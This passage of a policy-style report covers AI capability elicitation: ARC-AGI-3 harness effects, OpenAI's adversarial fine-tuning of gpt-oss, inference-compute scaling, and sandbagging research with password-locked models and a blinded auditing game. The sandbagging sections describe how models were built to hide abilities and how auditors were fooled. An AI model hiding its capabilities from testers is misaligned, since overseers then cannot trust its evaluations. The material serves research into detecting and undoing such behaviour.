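ARC Prize runs each test once, so differences of a point or two between the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance, and so may some of the odd dip at low effort in the Standard harness. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between the harnesses, which is large at every effort level.

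### Two questions, two labels

In "Two Harnesses, Two Questions", ARC Prize explains why it published both scores. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, which favours no provider. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games in this harness. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

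Adding a second harness was a better response to OpenAI's complaint than changing the Standard harness would have been. Because ARC Prize kept the old condition, readers can still compare Astra's 62.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. If it had switched every new test to the Provider Adapter, they could not have told how much of the rise came from the model. A treaty body could also respond to complaints about its reference protocol by keeping it and adding a second condition, at least until it had grounds for a new version.

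ARC Prize promised to report both results on its leaderboard from then on and to label each one clearly. Under its current testing policy, which is a little weaker, ARC Prize "may" use the two conditions but must still report the results separately and label each one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also defines both harnesses.

Some of the other rules haven't been updated. The policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, and according to its notes, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that. All twelve published Astra runs cost more, with the cheapest at $17,332. A non-profit can make an exception for an important model without much harm, but between rival governments, an unexplained exception to the budget would be grounds for rejecting the score.

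### How the scores travelled

The scores were not always quoted with their harness labels. The introduction to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. Many reports then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had done this itself, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still a large improvement.

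TNW also reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%. This matches the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced that figure with the best of the six runs.

Other outlets gave both scores but made mistakes in explaining them. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* says the 99.9% always needs a caveat, but it wrongly describes the standard test as removing the model's memory after every move. The visible notes remain. Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) says the special setup kept information from one attempt to the next, but it actually keeps information between requests. This matters because a model that remembered earlier attempts would no longer be seeing the game for the first time.

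In July, The Decoder had also compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, though OpenAI's figure came from the public games and Anthropic's from the semi-private ones. Even ARC Prize, in its own summary of the Astra results, wrote that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels without mentioning that this figure came from the Provider Adapter harness. An agreement could reduce such mistakes by requiring the name of every published score to include the harness, task set and reasoning effort.

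### With the incentives reversed

OpenAI wanted a high score. It thought 7.8% looked wrong for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game, so it investigated and published what it found. A government whose model had to stay under a limit would have been happy with 7.8%, and could have defended the plain harness as neutral without mentioning compaction.

Inspectors might not have found the problem. ARC Prize had nothing to gain from a low score and studied the replays closely, but it blamed the models in its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. An elicitation team should probably begin with the settings the developer uses in its own products, since these are easy to try and the developer has already found that they work.

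The Provider Adapter also depends on the developer's honesty, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A developer that wanted a low score could make its servers lose useful parts of that reasoning or write poor summaries, and an inspector who could only send requests would have trouble noticing. Inspectors who had the weights could run the model and manage its memory themselves. Finding abilities that a model had been trained to hide is a separate problem.

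The Provider Adapter also isn't a maximal-effort test. It uses ordinary product features, with no search for better prompts, no further training and no added tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and run code, and Astra wrote its own map readers, planners and maze solvers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a custom agent whose makers reported 100% on the public games in July at a cost of $2,986. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these entries, and it had already shown that a program replaying human moves can get 100% on the public set. Astra reached the top of the scale with product settings, so more elicitation could hardly have raised its score. On a harder test, the same settings might leave much of a model's ability unused.

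Astra's results had no legal consequences, so ARC Prize could publish both numbers without choosing between them. If an agreement had set a 70% threshold on this test, Astra would have scored below it in every Standard run and above it in every Provider Adapter run, which would call for a retest.

For the open-source systems it agrees to verify, ARC Prize has a rule that resembles a tolerance. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score only if the system's public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other. The limit is 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark whose two task sets are closer in difficulty. The rule compares task sets, not harnesses, but an agreement could similarly set a tolerance for each test. This would first require repeated runs under each harness to measure the ordinary variation. At Astra's prices, ten runs of the best Standard configuration would cost about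 $261,000.

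## gpt-oss: using a worst-case test as a ceiling on capability

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI could not add safeguards or cut off access after the release, so a team there first tried what a well-funded attacker might try. It trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measured the result. This took far more effort than switching on the product settings that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

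The retrained models stayed below OpenAI's threshold for serious danger, which helped the company decide to release gpt-oss. OpenAI treated its own best attempt as a ceiling on what other people could do with the model. Treaty inspectors who tried hard to raise a model's score and failed would similarly want to conclude that others could not raise it either.

### The ordinary tests and the adversarial ones

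OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model in its default state stayed below the indicators for High in all three areas on the company's usual tests.

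However, a default score can be almost meaningless when a model refuses to answer. The released model scored about 0% on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while human experts scored about 20%. A reference protocol that counted refusals as failures would have put gpt-oss at the bottom of the scale, even though anyone willing to train the refusals away could have gotten the answers.

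*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the adversarial versions of gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts), the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that area and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

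OpenAI first rewarded the model for answering requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version further in biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and another in cybersecurity, with a command line and practice puzzles. Throughout, it used the same methods it uses for its own reasoning models. It published only an outline of the procedure and did not release the adversarial versions.

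For comparison, they used OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had already placed below High, and three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on the four main tests.

| Test | Human baseline | gpt-oss against people | gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above | Below |
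| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | Between the two | About level |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert), 54% (higher expert baseline) | Below both | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same skill on unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below | Below |

On the practical-knowledge test, Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, whereas the model card puts o3 ahead. The results probably differ because they tested a near-final version and the card covers the released one. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found the adversarial versions about as good as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

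The cybersecurity version improved much less. The team trained it on 264 hacking puzzles of school, college and unclassified difficulty, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. It scored 3 points below o3 on that test, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, where they had to chain several steps into a complete attack, and no model completed any of the five unaided.

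Ending refusals and adding a browser had produced most of the gain in biology, but neither helped with hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found useful information by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from more general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. The team also trained the model on a stronger model's successful runs and let it choose among several proposed actions at each step, but neither raised scores by more than four points.

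### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even with this training. Comparison with o3 made that judgement easier, because OpenAI had placed o3 below High and a model that does worse than o3 should also be below High. But the tests used to place o3 could have missed something, and the team had not given o3 the same extra training. If o3 was actually above High, a lower score than o3's is only weak evidence that gpt-oss is below High.

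The company's other reason was that gpt-oss would add little to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The team hadn't retrained those models, so it probably underestimated them, and gpt-oss may have added even less than the comparison suggests. However, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could raise open models to High even if no single release made a large difference.

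That second reason would not work under a capability limit. Whether a model exceeds the threshold does not depend on how many similar models exist, and an agreement that allowed small additions would let the frontier rise gradually.

### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, received unpublished details of the data and harness, and had an hour to question its writers. According to OpenAI, they made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent.

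Several of these changes strengthened the tests. OpenAI added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures and built a new test of that skill from unpublished procedures, because a model may have seen the published ones. It also updated an old virology test, tried a stronger harness for hacking, and plotted how scores rose with the number of attempts. Other changes improved the reporting. OpenAI separated refusals from other failures, stated its assumptions about attackers with few resources, and explained its human baselines. Even so, the paper describes the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of an 80th-percentile expert, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus score.

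OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations. One was to run all the evaluations with a harness that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI expected little further gain from this. Another was to compare how refusals affect open and closed models. The third was to stop using ProtocolQA for the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly.

The ProtocolQA decision mattered because gpt-oss had matched or beaten strong human baselines on the threat questions and the practical-knowledge test. It stayed below the indicators for High capability in biology mainly because of its results on troubleshooting procedures. OpenAI's argument that dropping ProtocolQA would leave a major gap is reasonable, and the new TroubleshootingBench gave a similar result. But a developer that wants its model to stay below High has an interest in keeping tests on which the model scores poorly.

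METR (2025) published its own account of the review in October. It had made 17 recommendations, presumably most of the 22. OpenAI's guidelines limited it to proposing better elicitation or additional tests. Proposals had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. Such a deadline is normal before a product launch, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights doesn't face one.

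### Why failure proves less than success

In the model card, OpenAI describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", and later says the hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Both descriptions can be right, as some notation will show.

Let *s*(*m*) be the model's score with method *m*, where a method includes any extra training, the harness, the prompts and the computing budget. The most the model can do is the maximum of *s*(*m*) over every possible method. Testers try only some methods, a set *T*, and the best score in *T* can't be higher than that maximum. Any tested score is therefore a lower bound on the most the model can do.

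A decision about release concerns a narrower question, which is how well some particular adversary could do. Call the adversary's methods *A*. If the best method in *T* is at least as good as the best method in *A*, then the testers' score is an upper bound on the adversary's. Turning a failed test into a ceiling of this kind takes four premises:

1. The testers had at least as much skill, access and money as the adversary.
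2. Their methods included the adversary's, or worked at least as well.
3. Nobody finds a better method while people still rely on the result.
4. The tasks represent the danger, so that a model which fails them could not cause the harm in question.

Proving that a model *can* do something takes much less. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. It needed one piece of help that a more capable agent would not have needed, when it lost track of where its login details were. One run was enough to show that this was possible. The researchers could tell the agent it was being tested, because a published app demonstrates the ability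 whether or not the agent knew.

Kapoor and colleagues call this sort of test "upper-bound elicitation", meaning that it looks for the best an agent can do instead of its average. The name is a little misleading here, because the published app shows only the minimum the agent is capable of, and a bigger budget or a better harness might let it do more. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that one success is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

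Even when the method stays the same, repeated failure doesn't rule out that a model can sometimes complete a task. OpenAI ran 30 trials on its simulated networks. If a model has a probability *p* of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. This is still about 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, 30 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who made 12 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

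Researchers now widely accept that established methods cannot give high confidence about the worst a model could do. OpenAI's claim was more modest because it covered only a certain kind of attacker. It depends entirely on the four premises.

### Did the premises hold for gpt-oss?

OpenAI's case is strongest on skill and access. Its researchers used some of the best training methods in the industry on a model their own company had built, and they knew its training data. A criminal group would have none of these advantages.

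A state might have most of them, and more money. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At an assumed $2 per hour, this would cost $4.2 million, which is within the "millions of dollars" that the team gave its imaginary attacker. The team assumed that the attacker could not train such a model from scratch. The $4.2 million leaves out staff and failed experiments, but it makes that assumption look doubtful for a government.

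Few companies state exactly what adversary they have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gives one company 75% for explaining why its elicitation is thorough enough. That company's policy ties its elicitation effort to the resources of likely attackers but doesn't detail those resources. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes attackers by their technical skill at elicitation, knowledge of the dangerous field, and computing power. A treaty could specify each of these, for instance as a number of engineers, specialists and chip-hours.

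Even when the adversary is known, how much testing effort is enough remains an open question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that there is no clear stopping point because further improvement is always possible. Testers could put in more quality-weighted effort than the attacker would, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. That view is sensible for a company with many safety projects to fund, but for rival governments, a few million dollars of extra testing might cost much less than a dispute.

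OpenAI's coverage of the attacker's methods was weaker. Wallace and colleagues admit that their data was fairly small and incomplete and that their harnesses were simple. Other researchers had improved models' hacking with harnesses that record progress and assign subtasks. Such harnesses might have helped OpenAI's model, which the team saw waste time and give up early. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness was also partly responsible for what first looked like a weakness in the model. Google DeepMind's paper cites other researchers who improved results on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques.

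An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had kept out of the model. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material from the training data and halved some ordinary biology datasets. The team found that o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, did no better in biology, and took this as a sign that an attacker would not quickly gain much by putting such data back. The comparison suggests that halving the ordinary datasets made little difference, but it is weaker evidence about the filtered material. Wallace and colleagues say that adding back the filtered documents could raise scores further.

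Outsiders can at least check how thorough a test was. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model can't do dangerous hacking, recommends that testers document their elicitation and submit the report and transcripts for independent review. It treats evidence of further training as a particularly good sign, but acknowledges that all such evidence has limits. OpenAI's review process met much of this standard, although the reviewers had only a short time with the work and couldn't insist on changes.

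The premise that nobody will find a better method has to hold indefinitely for gpt-oss, because people can keep the weights for ever. The last premise, about the tasks, also needs judgement. Testers can't let amateurs build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. OpenAI argues that success on its hacking tests wouldn't prove High capability, but that failure strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need for High capability. The inference from failure is plausible when every real attack needs the skill the model lacks, but much less plausible if an attacker can get that skill from a human expert or another program.

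OpenAI can therefore fairly claim only that a team with the weights, the company's own training methods and a budget in the millions did not bring gpt-oss up to High on these tests by August 2025. Any ceiling in an agreement would also need to specify the effort, the access and the date.

### How much further a bigger budget goes

The effort put into a test can greatly change its result, even when testers only give the model more time to work. During the joint government exercise in 2025, doubling one open model's token budget on hard hacking puzzles brought almost no extra successes. AISI and Irregular, a company with its own private hacking tests, found that larger budgets did bring more successes with models that appeared from November 2025 onward.

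AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns. Both also used compaction or something similar. Recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

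Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, a suite of 71 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,550, which is small by government standards.

A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon, here the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that of the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. Under an agreement with an 8-hour limit, the most capable models would have passed with the small budget and failed with the large one.

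Small token budgets are especially misleading for long tasks, because tasks that take people longer generally use more tokens. AISI has a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set a lower limit would have seen every model fail, including those that could finish with more tokens.

Newer models also benefit more from large budgets than older ones. Among models from the past year, the fitted trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The elicitation gap of a reference protocol with a fixed budget would therefore tend to widen with each generation, so the parties couldn't measure the gap once and subtract it from every later score.

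The pattern doesn't hold on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. This was easy in the hacking tests because the model was told whether it had succeeded. An attacker on a real network would often find out too, but someone planning a laboratory experiment might have to wait weeks for a result.

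McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give the fuller account of these experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and deliberately used only simple, general techniques (larger budgets, compaction, and repeated submissions), so their results are also lower bounds. They warn that a curve can flatten because of a time limit or a turn cap, rather than because the model has reached the limit of its capability.

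The work by McFadyen and colleagues also raises a doubt about the gpt-oss study. Extra computation can go into one long attempt or many separate ones, and they found that separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a terminal. In its hacking tests, OpenAI used extra computation mainly to sample more next actions or more whole attempts. From those samples, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many tries may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but it is risky on a live system whose owners are watching. The paper reports no comparable test of much longer single attempts. Older models gained less from longer attempts in AISI's experiments, so the omission may have made little difference to OpenAI's results.

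### Margins, extrapolation and expiry dates

The usual response to an uncertain ceiling is a safety margin, which means the parties act when a model comes within some distance of the danger level. That way, missing a moderate amount of capability does no harm. The 2024 safety case template recommends cautious thresholds for this reason. Developers also use margins to cover the time between tests. According to Google DeepMind's paper, some developers define these margins in months and others in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

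Choosing the size of the margin is hard. In AISI's two examples, horizons grew sixfold and sevenfold with a larger budget. If 14-hour tasks were the danger level and inspectors used only 2.5 million tokens, they would have to impose restrictions at about 2 hours, including on many models that pose no danger under any budget. Since newer models gain more from larger budgets, even a factor of seven may soon be too small. AISI also cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. A margin of four times the effective compute wouldn't cover that, and it would already be needed to cover the months between tests.

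Testers can get a less arbitrary figure by extrapolating. They run the model at several budgets, draw the curve, and read off the score at the budget an adversary could afford. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points. If that rate held, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens, which would cost less than $800 per attempt even at the price of AISI's most expensive runs. Budgets this large are realistic, since a recent model used up to a billion tokens in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models try to rebuild existing programs.

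But the line must bend at some point, since no model can succeed more than 100% of the time, and the low-compute runs don't show where. A small number of attempts also leaves the line's slope uncertain. The test may run out of harder tasks before the line bends. In an earlier post, AISI said its longest hacking task was 12 hours long, so an estimate of 14 hours probably depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AISI is working on methods to forecast the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones, but lists this as an open problem.

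Most importantly, the curve describes only the methods the testers used. It can show what the same harness would do with more tokens, which is useful when a rival's main advantage is money. A better harness or further training would put the model on a different curve. If inspectors had drawn a curve for Astra in ARC Prize's Standard harness, it would not have shown the jump that came with the Provider Adapter.

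The parties can allow for elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet by giving the result an expiry date. They accept it for, say, six months, then retest the same model with the best methods available. Choosing the period requires a forecast, and forecasts in this field fail quickly. AISI had fitted a trend to models' horizons on hacking tasks at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded it. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. This example involves new models rather than a better way of using an old one, but nobody has a more reliable way to predict when the next good elicitation method will appear.

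If the developer still controls a model, a wrong guess can often be corrected. Inspectors can retest sooner when someone publishes a new technique, and the developer can restrict the model if it now exceeds the limit. With open weights, a later test can reveal the problem, but nobody can recall the copies. An agreement that permitted open release would need either a margin large enough to cover every improvement in elicitation for as long as people might use the model, or a much lower threshold for release.

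## Sandbagging experiments: can testers find capability that is being hidden?

OpenAI had no reason to hide gpt-oss's abilities from its own testers. Under a capability limit, the owner of the model being inspected would gain from a low score, and the model might also underperform deliberately without the owner's involvement.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad et al., 2026) cites experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to, though only in controlled settings. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer can also hide a dangerous ability by accident while trying to remove it. The developer would then report a low score in good faith, and inspectors would still need to find the ability.

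Real cases of sandbagging are hard to study because a model that hides an ability well looks just like one that lacks it. Researchers therefore build models with a hidden ability they can verify, then see whether testers can recover it.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password let the researchers measure what the model could really do, which a real inspector can't. They then tried to recover that performance without the password.

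They hid four skills: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024.

Supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples of good answers, worked best. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. On the task of explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning never brought the model up to the level it reached with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well.

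Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. But training was not very effective when it used a subject in which the model had never hidden anything. Testers would therefore need good examples from some part of the area the model is hiding.

The examples also have to be good. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below its true level, however many examples it got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from tests like Anthropic's on Claude 3, where the examples came from an earlier version of Claude. The problem would be bigger for a limit on the most advanced models, because if a state has a model that can do something nobody else's experts or models can do, inspectors have no source of correct examples.

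Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, because testers only need to recognise a good answer, not produce one. It recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks, but only if the locked model still produced some correct answers for the testers to reward. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at the subject. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

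These experiments were a fairly easy test of elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to simulate a developer determined to fool auditors, as Volkswagen was with its cars' emissions. They warned that such a developer might also make its model resist fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

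### The auditing game

The 2024 researchers knew that their models were hiding capabilities. Inspectors would have to work out whether a model was hiding any, and they could do harm by accusing an honest party. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this harder problem in an experiment they published in December 2025.

A red team of three or four people chose the tests and prepared five models for each of two games, some sandbagging and the rest honest. A blue team of similar size had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one, with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

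The first game was a rehearsal in which the red team made only a token effort. The three honest models were unaltered public models. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the honest models.

For the final game, the red team made two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from Llama 3.3 70B. Unless they received a password, they imitated a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did this on many tests, Oak only on the InterCode hacking puzzles. The honest models were Baobab, Maple and Yew. The red team had trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and Maple to switch languages while reasoning, to make them look suspicious. Oak had Baobab's habits too, so the habits alone didn't show which models were honest. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which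 made it look like a bigger model.

The blue team had the models' weights, could change any input, and could compare each model with a trusted reference, the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. It was not allowed to compare the five models with each other or to work out which public models they came from. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them on up to 16 correct examples from a stronger model. The team didn't learn its first-phase results until the second phase was over.

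| Model | Truth | Blue team's suspicion without training | Blue team's suspicion with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would have got two or three right. After the first phase, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worst offender. It was right about Oak partly by luck, because it was less suspicious of Oak's results on the hacking puzzles than of those on a reasoning test, where Oak was hiding nothing. The team's percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules gave it a reason to go above 90%.

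### How each method did

Reading transcripts had worked in the rehearsal because one of the sandbaggers had learned from deliberately bad answers and sometimes made absurd mistakes, such as multiplying a value by 10 for no reason. But Cedar had learned to make the ordinary mistakes of a real, weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

Much about the honest models also looked suspicious. An automated reviewer thought Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond was suspiciously close to 50%. The team was suspicious of Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they had expected a model of its apparent size to be better. Yew was the same model as the trusted reference. Inspectors could make the same mistake if they judged a country's model by how much computing power went into it and the developer had wasted some of that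 power.

The team based most of its first-phase verdicts on whether different prompts produced surprising improvements. It tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses. Cedar improved less than some honest models, and each honest model responded to different prompts, so the trusted reference was a poor guide to what was normal. The best result was an 8-point gain for Oak on the hacking puzzles.

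The team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it works. It trained them to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. This was the best evidence of the first phase, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it. Double negatives also set off the probes, and the team saw this happen in Baobab but couldn't correct for it. The probes didn't work at all on Oak, which the team discovered when it told Oak to sandbag and the probe scores didn't go up.

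In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on one correct answer to a test and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar improved so much on several tests that the team correctly changed its mind about it. The team also became less suspicious of Maple. But it wrongly cleared Oak, because it had trained Oak only on reasoning and coding examples, which didn't bring out its hidden hacking ability. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking puzzles, or to train Yew at all.

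None of the models improved after being trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and most scores fell, although earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way. OpenAI began its work on gpt-oss with similar training, but a refusal rate near zero doesn't show that a model has stopped hiding abilities.

### What the researchers found afterwards

After the answers were revealed, the researchers trained Oak on a single correct hacking example, which the blue team hadn't had time to do. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by 35 points, which the researchers believe would have convinced the team. Fine-tuning on one correct example from the right test thus recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers.

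Honest models sometimes improved as well. Showing Baobab a single example raised its score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points, and the trusted reference gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. Nearly every model's score jumped on a noughts-and-crosses test, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves from the example. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time the testers would probably have cleared Yew and caught Oak, but that some of the false alarms would have been hard to avoid.

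The way the team measured these gains may have added to the problem. The team trained for many rounds and kept the one with the best test score, which makes any model's improvement look somewhat larger than it is. Inspectors could avoid this by measuring the gain on held-out tasks.

Other methods were less useful even with hindsight. Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt whatever is suppressing an ability. On average, the best noisy score was 9% above the normal score on tests where a model was sandbagging and 4% above it elsewhere, but the pattern was inconsistent. Probes trained on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes. The researchers also used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features with readable descriptions. It found a feature in Cedar about acknowledging possibly incorrect information, but it also found a refusal feature in the honest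 Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers couldn't agree on whether the tool would have helped.

The blinded results show what one small team achieved in 240 person-hours, while the later results show only what a team that knew where to look could have found. The game had ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate error rates. Both final sandbaggers came from the same original model, and every test had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about its situation and adapts to the testers. But a model that, unlike Cedar and Oak, has to reason about when to sandbag might reveal the sandbagging in that reasoning.

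In the game, undoing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, which is the most useful result for a two-track design. Inspectors who fine-tune a model on good examples get a better estimate of what it can do, whether or not anyone was hiding anything. They need weights or equivalent access, but they don't have to prove bad faith first. Taylor and colleagues similarly advise developers to train on examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging.

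### Experiments in 2026

Later work has mostly confirmed that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning worked on all of them and adding noise on none. They also matched fine-tuning without any training. They compared a model's internal activity when answering honestly with its activity when sandbagging, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to its honest value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions.

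Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough to find the direction. But the researchers could get honest answers by using the password, while inspectors would need some other situation in which they knew the model was doing its best. The method was also less reliable on some other models. It recovered only 44% of the gap on a locked version of Google's Gemma 2 that other researchers had released, and it failed on a tougher kind of lock.

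Le and colleagues examined one model closely. As they moved an internal setting towards its honest value, the model's score stayed low until about 60% of the way there, then rose sharply. If other models hide abilities in the same way, testers can't conclude much when several mild interventions have no effect.

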